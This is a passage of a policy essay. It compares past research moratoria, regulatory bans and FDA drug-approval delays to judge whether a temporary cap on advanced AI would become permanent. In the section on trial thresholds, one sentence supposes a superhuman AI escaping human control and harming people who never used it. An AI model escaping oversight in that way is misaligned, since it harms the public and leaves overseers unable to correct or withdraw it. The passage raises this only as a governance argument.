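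A safety rule that survived fifty years of argument about evidence may therefore fall within two years of a president deciding it was an obstacle. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that restrictions become permanent, but less so for anyone who wants a restriction to end when the danger does, because the president could have issued the order whether or not the rule was still needed. *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* (Greenwald, 2026), written for a group that promotes advanced reactors, urges the government to use the best available science and a process that keeps the public's trust. The industry has good reason to care about that, since one serious accident at a new plant could bring the old rules back.

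Nobody can yet tell whether looser rules will produce cheaper reactors, because a commercial plant takes years to build. Pielke thinks American companies will also have to settle on a few designs and build each many times, as South Korea did. They are currently pursuing several competing designs.

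## Research moratoria and other temporary bans: which were lifted

The nuclear bans that ended had lasted decades, but some pauses on scientific research have ended much sooner. Biologists imposed the best-known pause on themselves in 1974 and lifted most of it seven months later. Other restrictions have lasted for decades, even though some expire every year unless Congress renews them and others were due for review by a set date.

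### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into the DNA of another. They usually put the gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA inside a bacterium, and the bacterium copied it whenever it divided. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the controversy to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop, and Mertz dropped it.

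In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. They could not enforce the request, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed.

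The pause had no end date. It would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. In the last paragraph of the letter, the signatories asked for even less, only "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions. They did not require proof that the experiments were safe, which is the condition Barnett fears for AI. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, where people would have to decide whether to continue the pause.

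About 150 people attended that meeting, at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that the participants wanted most of the work to go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. They described four levels:

- Minimal risk required ordinary good practice, such as laboratory coats, prompt disinfection and no eating at the bench.
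- Low risk added safety cabinets for procedures that might create a spray, and a ban on sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth.
- Moderate risk added gloves, air pressure kept below that of the surrounding building, and microbes that had trouble multiplying outside a laboratory.
- High risk required air locks, showers on the way out, treatment of all waste, and microbes that scientists had rigorously tested for their inability to escape.

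Scientists could usually work with frog DNA in the second kind of laboratory, for example, but monkey DNA needed the third because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people. They were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins, or to grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

Containment also let biologists learn how dangerous their experiments were, while a total ban would have left them knowing no more than they did in 1974. According to *Trust in Science*, a paper comparing the episode with the ban on editing human embryos, Philippe Kourilsky, who was at Asilomar, wondered how anyone could discover the real danger without experimenting and so taking some risk. Under the graded system, biologists could do an experiment of uncertain risk in a very secure laboratory and use what they learned to decide whether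 the next one needed as much security.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the country, turned the Asilomar scheme into binding guidelines for its grantees in mid-1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how each experiment was assigned two levels of containment. The physical level ranged from P1 (a hospital diagnostic laboratory) to P4 (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves), and the biological level depended on how unlikely the host bacterium was to survive outside the laboratory. Stronger containment of one kind could partly make up for weaker containment of the other.

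The NIH soon began to relax the guidelines. In June 1977 a workshop of experts agreed that the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, which biologists used for most of this work, was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Changing the rules still took another year and a half, which Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, calls a long struggle in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The revision of December 1978 lowered containment levels generally and exempted the safest experiments.

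It also let anybody propose further changes. The NIH would publish each proposal at least thirty days before its advisory committee met, the committee would discuss it in public and vote, and an official would decide. Under this process, the agency revised the guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the larger changes. The NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain in January 1980 and cut containment levels again that November. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research, which made up about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies, from the guidelines. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

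Congress could have made the rules on recombinant DNA much slower to relax by writing them into law. Members introduced sixteen bills on the subject in 1977, and proposals over those years included a complete moratorium until a risk assessment was finished. None reached the floor of either chamber. If one had passed, relaxing the rules would probably have required another law.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to recombinant DNA work at the two highest containment levels, P3 and P4, at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied the research. The board's members, who included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, had known nothing about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH's guidelines with a few additions, which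 the council accepted in February 1977. Laypeople who could have extended the halt chose not to, though having national guidelines to adopt made this easier.

The scientists who asked for the 1974 pause were among those who most wanted to get back to work, and some had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the letter's signatories, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. So there was strong pressure to lift the restriction, and the danger turned out to be smaller than feared. The recombinant DNA case is therefore much weaker evidence about what happens when a danger is real, or when the people asking for a pause would not mind if it continued.

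The rules that replaced the moratorium have also lasted. In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning them into a voluntary code, but the committee eventually kept them compulsory by 17 votes to 3. They were still in force in August 2026, when NIH proposed replacing them after nearly fifty years (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The new policy would cover all biohazards but remove red tape for low-risk research.

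### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments make a pathogen more dangerous, often to learn which natural strains might become a threat. In 2011 two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. Leading flu researchers responded in January 2012 with a voluntary pause that was meant to last sixty days but lasted a year.

The US government began its own pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers to halt work already under way. Funding could resume once the government consulted its scientific advisers and adopted a policy for reviewing such projects.

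The advisers reported in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted a review process on 19 December 2017. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, after three years and two months. As with recombinant DNA, case-by-case review replaced a general halt. During the pause, the NIH had exempted about half of the 21 projects it originally stopped.

Barnett counts this as a moratorium that officials soon lifted, which was accurate in 2023. But by then the Covid pandemic had made the research far more controversial, because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until the White House had written a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, in early September 2025, but is dated 20 July 2026.

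The completed policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), continues the suspension until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new review bodies. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was due in mid-November, but the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, until mid-January 2027. In September 2026, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

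For some of this research, the pause has now become a ban on funding. The U.S. government's policy lists seven outcomes, among them making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines and reviving an extinct one. Agencies may not fund an experiment that aims at any of these outcomes, achieves one or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could have serious consequences for society. Under the policy, such work "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Research that merely might produce one of the outcomes can be funded once an independent board concludes that it falls outside the ban. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

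The ban covers more pathogens than the 2014 pause did. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new one is based on the possible consequences of the work. That makes sense if the danger depends more on what a scientist does to a microbe than on which microbe it is, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter control of this research, said in an article carried by Huxiu that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. A researcher who fails to recognise and report a prohibited result can lose federal grants for up to five years, so many will probably avoid borderline experiments instead of submitting them for review.

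Privately funded research is still legal, because banning it would take an act of Congress. But most American academic biologists depend on federal grants, which were available for this research for a little over seven years after the pause was lifted in 2017.

### Embryo research: a missing board and a yearly rider

American restrictions on embryo research began with a review requirement that was not intended as a ban. From 1975, federal regulations barred the health department from funding any study involving human in vitro fertilisation (IVF) until an Ethics Advisory Board had given its opinion on it. The department did not have a working board until 1978. Pierre Soupart, a scientist at Vanderbilt University, had already applied for funding to study whether IVF damaged embryos' chromosomes.

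In 1979 the board concluded that research of this kind could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions, including that no embryo should develop in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. The secretary of the department did not act on the report. In 1980 the board's charter and funding lapsed, and nobody renewed them. The regulation still required every application to go to the board, which no longer existed. Soupart died in 1981 without receiving the grant.

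This was an almost pure de facto ban, because no official had to refuse an application or defend a refusal, and applicants had no decision to appeal. To end the ban, someone had to appoint a new board or abolish the requirement, and any politician who did either would have had to take a public position on embryos. The department drafted a charter for a new board in 1988 and then dropped it. Congress abolished the requirement in June 1993, thirteen years after the board ceased to exist.

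Federal funding did not follow. In 1994 an NIH panel recommended that the government fund some embryo research. President Clinton accepted part of the advice but refused to pay for creating embryos for research. In January 1996, after Republicans had taken control of Congress, they added a rider, a provision on a separate subject, to a spending bill. This rider, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, forbids the department to fund the creation of embryos for research or any research that destroys them.

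A rider on an annual spending bill lasts only as long as the bill does. Dickey-Wicker therefore expires every year, and Congress has renewed it every year for three decades, under both parties. Renewal takes little effort, since the drafters start from last year's text. Removing the paragraph would start a fight over embryos in the middle of negotiations to keep the government open, and few legislators have thought the research worth that. The limited term has made almost no difference. (How often expiry dates work in general is a separate question.)

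Officials narrowed the ban without repealing it. In 1998 privately funded scientists extracted stem cells from human embryos for the first time. The following January the health department's lawyers concluded that stem cells were not embryos, so the government could fund research on the cells if someone else had paid for the step that destroyed the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited the funding to cell lines that already existed, and President Obama removed that limit in 2009. A judge briefly stopped the funding in 2010 on the ground that it violated Dickey-Wicker, but an appeals court disagreed. The rider stayed in place, but it did not stop research that its sponsors would probably have opposed.

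Britain instead created an independent regulator for the field through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, as Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues (2019) describe in *Oversight of emerging science and technology*. The act lets scientists study embryos up to fourteen days old with a licence. A British applicant needs a body's approval, as Soupart did, but the law requires that body to exist.

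The sponsors of the Dickey-Wicker rider objected to destroying embryos, and presumably wanted the ban to last as long as they could get it renewed. Their objection was moral, so no laboratory result could remove it. The rider is therefore not simply a temporary measure that lasted longer than intended, but it does show that a one-year term by itself does very little to help a ban's opponents.

### The rider on heritable genome editing

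Congress passed a second rider in December 2015, the same year Chinese scientists first reported editing the genes of human embryos. An American company or university that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin thirty days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA from spending money to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The law then treats the application as not received, so the thirty-day period never starts.

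Congress has also renewed this provision every year. Congress came closest to dropping the provision in 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill. The full committee put it back within weeks.

Besides "designer babies", the rider covers a procedure that reduces the risk of inherited mitochondrial disease, so American doctors cannot ask the FDA to consider a trial of it. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy, and can pass severe disease to their children. Doctors can reduce the risk by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria. Daughters pass the donor's mitochondria to later generations, so the procedure counts as heritable. Britain legalised it under licence in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors there reported the births of eight children conceived this way.

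Many scientists supported some kind of provisional moratorium on heritable editing in 2015. At an international summit that December, the organisers said clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that a proposed use was appropriate. Experiments can in principle satisfy the safety condition, but nobody has said how to tell when society agrees. Congress's version has no exit condition, though it could lapse each year and so far has not.

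### Commercial whaling

By the 1970s commercial hunting had reduced several species of large whale to a few per cent of their former numbers. The member governments of the International Whaling Commission had repeatedly set catch limits too high, partly because the commission's scientists could not agree on how many whales were left. In July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. Indigenous communities could continue subsistence hunting.

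The commission still describes this as a pause. Under the resolution, it was to assess by 1990 at the latest how the decision had affected whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision". This clause requires members to review the limit, but the limit stays at zero unless they agree on another. Changing it takes three-quarters of the votes cast, as adopting it did. The rule that protected the whaling countries in 1982 has since protected the moratorium, because just over a quarter of the votes can block any change.

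Scientists spent years designing a formula to set safe catches even when estimates of whale numbers are poor. They tested it on simulated populations and unanimously recommended it to the International Whaling Commission. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, Philip Hammond, the chairman of its scientific committee, resigned. The commission's members accepted the formula the next year but refused to use it until they had agreed on a system of inspection, and talks on that broke down in 2006.

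By then, many governments no longer saw whale numbers as the main issue. They opposed killing whales for profit even where a species was plentiful, as minke whales are in some seas. The moratorium therefore stayed in place even after there was a workable way to handle the uncertainty about stocks that members had used to justify it. Whether this counts as entrenchment depends on whether cruelty is a good enough reason for a ban on its own. Opponents of whaling think it is, and some of them already wanted a permanent ban in 1982.

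The countries that disagreed found ways around the rule. Norway had lodged a formal objection, which exempted it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan hunted under an exception for scientific research. Its last proposal to relax the moratorium lost by 41 votes to 27 in September 2018, and in 2019 it left the commission and openly restarted commercial whaling in its own waters. The zero limit is still in force after forty years, but it mostly binds countries that do not want to hunt whales.

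### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground beneath it, which people hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms over about six months to find out how residents would react. By the end, roughly a quarter said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over American land without special authorisation.

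Unlike the pauses on research, the FAA's 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land was never meant to be temporary. It had no end date or review, though the FAA could lift it at any time. It was also a cap, since companies could still build and fly any airliner that stayed below the speed limit. The rule limited speed, although the objection was to noise. In 1973 nobody knew how to build a supersonic airliner without a loud boom, so limiting speed also limited noise. But the ban would still have applied to a quiet supersonic airliner, so companies had less reason to develop one.

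The FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over land gave manufacturers little reason to develop quieter aircraft, and without quieter aircraft, the FAA had little reason to revisit the ban. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, burned a lot of fuel per passenger, sold poorly and might have failed anyway. Research on quieter designs continued, mostly at NASA. In January 2025 a small aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic exceeded the speed of sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. It flew at an altitude and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards.

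In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land within 180 days and replace it with a noise-based standard. As with the radiation standard for nuclear plants, a president ordered a change that decades of complaints had not achieved, though in this case the technology had also changed.

### The nuclear-test moratorium of 1958

The 1958 halt to nuclear tests is Barnett's main example of a moratorium that became a permanent ban, but several events before the 1963 treaty do not fit that description.

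The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, including underground, in the autumn of 1958 as they began negotiating a treaty in Geneva. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year at a time, as long as the talks made progress and the parties were setting up a system of inspection. No agreement bound any of them to the suspension. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined the suspension, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

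The nuclear testing moratorium ended after 34 months when one of its members, the Soviet Union, resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later. In October the Soviets set off the largest bomb ever exploded, and 1962 had more nuclear tests than any other year.

The treaty came nearly two years after that, following the Cuban missile crisis. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections were needed to check for hidden explosions. The negotiators meant it to be permanent and gave it unlimited duration. The moratorium probably helped, since negotiators worked out much of the treaty's content in the talks that accompanied it. But the case fits neither of Barnett's groups, because the temporary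 halt collapsed and the narrower ban that followed was never temporary.

The American halt to nuclear testing that began in 1992 is a better example of a temporary ban that lasted. Congress ordered a nine-month suspension, President Clinton extended it in 1993, and more than thirty years after it began the United States had still not conducted another nuclear test explosion. The comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996, which was meant to replace the suspension, has never come into force, as Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. But few people would say the suspension had outlived its purpose and should have been lifted. American laboratories learned to maintain old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so the government had less reason to test, and it still wanted other countries not to test.

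### Why these cases give no base rate

The table sets out the cases, with durations up to December 2026 unless it gives another date.

| Restriction | Stated term or exit condition | Who could lift it | What happened | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evaluation or adequate containment | Scientists themselves | Graded containment replaced most of it | 7 months |
| Cambridge DNA halt, 1976 | Six months | City council | Local rules replaced it | About 7 months |
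| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Sixty days | The researchers | Lifted late | 12 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | New review policy | Health department | Case-by-case review replaced it | 38 months |
| Gain-of-function suspension, 2025 | New policy, then guidance and review bodies | White House and agencies | Extended; funding ban for some work | 16 months by September 2026 |
| IVF research without ethics board, 1980 | A board's review | Health secretary or Congress | Congress abolished the requirement | 13 years |
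| Dickey-Wicker, 1996 | One year | Congress | Renewed every year | 30 years |
| Heritable editing rider, 2015 | One year | Congress | Renewed every year | 11 years |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Review by 1990 | Three-quarters of votes | Still in force | 40 years |
| Supersonic flight over land, 1973 | None | FAA | President ordered repeal in 2025 | 52 years to the order |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | A year at a time | Each government | Collapsed | 34 months |
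| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | President and Congress | Extended | Over 30 years |

The table doesn't give a single chance that a temporary cap on AI would last, because the share of bans that ended depends heavily on which ones count as temporary. Sponsors presented eight of the twelve as provisional, and five of those eight ended. Including the two yearly riders, which are legally temporary, makes it five of ten. Treating the gain-of-function measures of 2014 and 2025 as one interrupted restriction makes it four of seven, without the riders. One of the endings was the Soviet Union's return to testing, which would not be a success to anyone who wants an AI cap to end safely.

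Barnett's own list has the same problem. It counts the FDA's 2013 action on genetic screening as a quickly lifted moratorium, but that action was mainly a warning letter telling one company, 23andMe, to stop selling its health reports until the agency had cleared them. The restriction ended, but it has little in common with a global limit on whaling.

The sample is also biased, because people remember some cases much better than others. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control but tend to forget technologies that nobody built. For example, most of the thirty-odd states that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. Maas also cites the mechanical sawmill, which a list of famous bans would omit because English investors avoided it for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament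 had banned it.

Maas concludes that people underestimate how often societies have held back from a technology. This bias could make temporary bans seem either more or less likely to become permanent than they are. Long bans attract more attention, as each year of whaling disputes produces more articles about the moratorium. Short pauses that worked leave little trace, and there may have been hundreds of them in hospitals, universities and city councils. But a restriction that ended a technology early on may also have been forgotten, along with the technology itself.

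A ban can also last because its original reason still holds, not because it has become entrenched. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment still serves the moral view that produced it, and whether the whaling moratorium has outlived its reason depends on which reason is meant. A cap on AI that lasted forty years because superhuman systems remained dangerous throughout would look the same as these cases in a table.

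Even with perfect definitions, there would be too few cases to estimate how often pauses end. If the eight pauses were a random sample of all pauses in history, five endings out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the pauses are neither a random sample nor independent. Six of the twelve rows concern American biology, and the people who designed the later controls on pathogens had Asilomar in mind. The two riders persist through the same annual spending process, so they are closer to one observation than two.

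## Drug approval: what caution costs and how delay was shortened

In the United States and most other countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. Nobody plans to lift this requirement, so its history can't show how often temporary restrictions last. It does show what happens when a product must be proven safe before anyone can benefit from it, and Barnett fears governments will require the same proof from AI developers. Economists have also been able to measure the losses from delay, because most delayed drugs eventually reach the market and researchers can then estimate how many patients would have taken them sooner.

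### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

From 1938, an American company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, though not that it worked. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days (180 if it needed longer), the company could start selling. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain, where some women took it for morning sickness. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back as incomplete. Reports of nerve damage worried her, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. There were eventually some 10,000 such babies worldwide. The application was still pending, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew it in March 1962.

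Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962. They required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that a drug worked, and they let the FDA stop companies from testing it on people. Companies could previously sell a new drug if the FDA did not object, but now they had to wait for the agency's approval, however long that took.

The 1962 amendments did not fit the disaster very well. Thalidomide was dangerous, but it worked as a sedative, and the FDA already had the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market. A Cato Institute article on myths about the case (2024) points out that the agency had not rejected thalidomide when the news broke and might well have approved it eventually. The article also quotes two drug researchers who think the amendments would not have kept it out.

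This is a little unfair to Kelsey, who had noticed a real problem. But Americans escaped largely because their regulator was slow while Germans and Britons were taking the drug. Waiting helps a country learn about a danger if other countries go ahead, and the FDA would have learned much less under a worldwide halt.

### Why one mistake is easier to see

A regulator can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, or it can hold back a good one. Both mistakes can kill people. When the FDA approves a bad drug, the victims are identifiable people with doctors and often lawyers. When it holds back a good heart drug, the patients who would have lived die of heart disease. Their families have no reason to blame the agency, and usually nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved.

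Officials therefore have much more to fear from approving a drug too early than too late. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol for people who had survived a heart attack, and estimated that it could save 7,000 to 10,000 American lives a year. Critics replied that each earlier year of delay must have led to as many deaths. That reasoning is sound for avoidable delay, but the results of the large Norwegian trial that showed the benefit had come out only that April. Until then the FDA had mostly been waiting for evidence, and it could have shortened that wait only by accepting weaker evidence.

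### How many drugs disappeared after 1962

American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962. The average fell to 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Introductions of other new drugs, such as new combinations of old ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94 between the same periods.

The economist Sam Peltzman used these figures in 1973 to make the first serious estimate of the losses caused by the amendments. His statistical model predicted the number of new drugs from the earlier size of the market, since companies develop more drugs when they expect to sell more. The model fitted the years before 1962 well. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is hostile to the agency, reports that the model predicted 41 new chemical entities a year for the period after 1962. The actual number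 was about 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the difference to the new law.

Peltzman then weighed the money consumers no longer wasted on ineffective drugs against the value of effective drugs that never reached the American market, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. He found that the lost value was much larger, and put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all drug spending.

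The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that nothing else changed in 1962. The number of new chemical entities peaked at over 50 a year in the late 1950s and was already falling before the amendments took effect. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries of the post-war years, and thalidomide made companies everywhere more careful. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable law for most of that time. That leaves a factor of about two to attribute to American regulation, or somewhat more if Britain's own, milder safety checks also slowed its companies.

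Peltzman also thought that few of the drugs sold before the 1962 law were useless, because doctors would soon stop prescribing a drug that didn't work. He found little sign that they had done so more often before the law than after it. But many patients recover whatever they take, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 ineffective. Many of these were combinations or copies rather than new chemical entities, so the figure doesn't directly refute Peltzman, but it suggests that the law prevented more waste than he thought.

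Peltzman's work did not persuade officials, who argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly fallen. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" policymakers gave such studies. The amendments probably did prevent some useful drugs from reaching patients, but twenty-five a year is better treated as an upper limit than as a best guess.

### The drug lag

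William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, which avoided the need for a model. He looked at new drugs in several fields of medicine that became available in either country between 1962 and 1971. Of 180 drugs, 82 reached both countries, 77 reached only Britain and 21 reached only the United States. Among the drugs that reached both, Britain was first about twice as often as the United States. This difference became known as the drug lag.

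FDA reviews slowed from an average of about seven months in the late 1950s to more than two years by 1992, when Congress stepped in again. Companies also had to run longer trials before applying, and some American firms built factories abroad so they could sell their drugs there first.

But getting more drugs, or getting them sooner, does not always improve medicine. One of the British drugs Wardell wanted for Americans was practolol, which he thought could save 10,000 lives a year in the United States. It helped some heart patients but damaged the eyes of others, blinding a few, and Britain had to restrict it in the mid-1970s. The lag spared American patients that harm, so an estimate that counts only the benefits of earlier access overstates the harm of delay.

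### How strict a trial should be

To get a drug approved, a company usually needs trial results that a useless drug would match by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. The FDA applies roughly the same threshold whether the disease is mild or deadly. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* what threshold would do the least total harm.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the work, set out the method. They assume that a new drug has an even chance of working. If it doesn't, it still has side effects, which harm the *n* patients who take it in the trial and, if the FDA approves it, all *N* people with the disease. If the drug does work, rejecting it leaves those *N* people without it, and each extra trial participant delays it slightly for everybody. The expected harm is:

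½ × [*c*₁*n* + *c*₁*N* × P(approve a useless drug)] + ½ × [*γc*₂*nN* + *c*₂*N* × P(reject a working drug)]

Here *c*₁ is the harm that a useless drug does to each patient, which they set at 0.07 for every disease. The severity of the disease, *c*₂, runs from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death, and they estimated it from 2010 American figures on death and disability. The small constant *γ* sets how much each extra participant delays the drug. They then found the trial size and pass mark that minimized the total.

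| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the 2019 version, the best threshold was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, and about twice as high as it should be for prostate cancer, which is milder. A patient with pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a drug that fails, but may lose years of life by not getting one that works.

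These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that half of candidate drugs work. With the same formula, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer falls from about 28% to about 13% if one candidate in three works, and to about 4% if only one in ten does. A looser standard might also lower the share of candidates that work, because companies would have more reason to submit doubtful drugs. The argument for treating deadly diseases differently still holds, but there is little support for a threshold of 28%.

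The same arithmetic can also justify requiring much stricter proof for superhuman AI than for drugs. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and the regulator can withdraw it, whereas a superhuman AI that had escaped human control would also harm people who never used it, and nobody could withdraw it.

### AIDS activists and accelerated approval

HIV is in the middle of the table because doctors could treat it by 2010. In the mid-1980s, a diagnosis of AIDS usually meant death within a year or two, so patients had little interest in being protected from side effects. They were also young, organised and angry, which made them more visible than the people harmed by delays in approval usually are.

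The FDA could move quickly when the evidence was strong. In a trial of AZT, the first AIDS drug, 19 patients on the placebo died, compared with one on the drug. The researchers stopped the trial early, in September 1986, and the agency approved AZT the following March. But other drugs were slow to follow. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175 of them. Later that month the agency published rules, already in preparation, for faster approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases. Activists from the group ACT UP taught themselves how trials work and won seats on the committees that design them. From 1989, thousands of patients received an experimental drug called ddI outside the trials while these were still running.

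In December 1992 the FDA adopted a procedure called accelerated approval, which let companies sell a drug for a serious disease before showing that patients lived longer or felt better. A company first had to show that the drug improved something measurable sooner that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as the count of immune cells that HIV destroys. It then had to run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if those trials failed. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made HIV treatable, in 42 days.

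Some activists began to worry that the FDA was moving too fast. In 1994 members of the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the agency to require a larger trial of the drug saquinavir before approving it, because doctors were prescribing drugs without knowing which ones prolonged life. The request infuriated other activists.

A provisional permission can also outlast its justification. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the company contested withdrawal and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. In late 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

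Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that the FDA's published descriptions of its four fast routes to approval, which include accelerated approval, mention no change in the statistical threshold. The agency sped up the collection and review of evidence on drugs for deadly diseases, but it still required results that were just as unlikely to arise by chance.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Even after a company had finished its trials, its application could wait a long time because the FDA had too few reviewers and Congress had not wanted to pay for more. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug companies fees to fund reviews of their applications. In return, the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide. It now aims to approve or reject 90% of important "priority" drugs within six months and 90% of other new drugs within ten.

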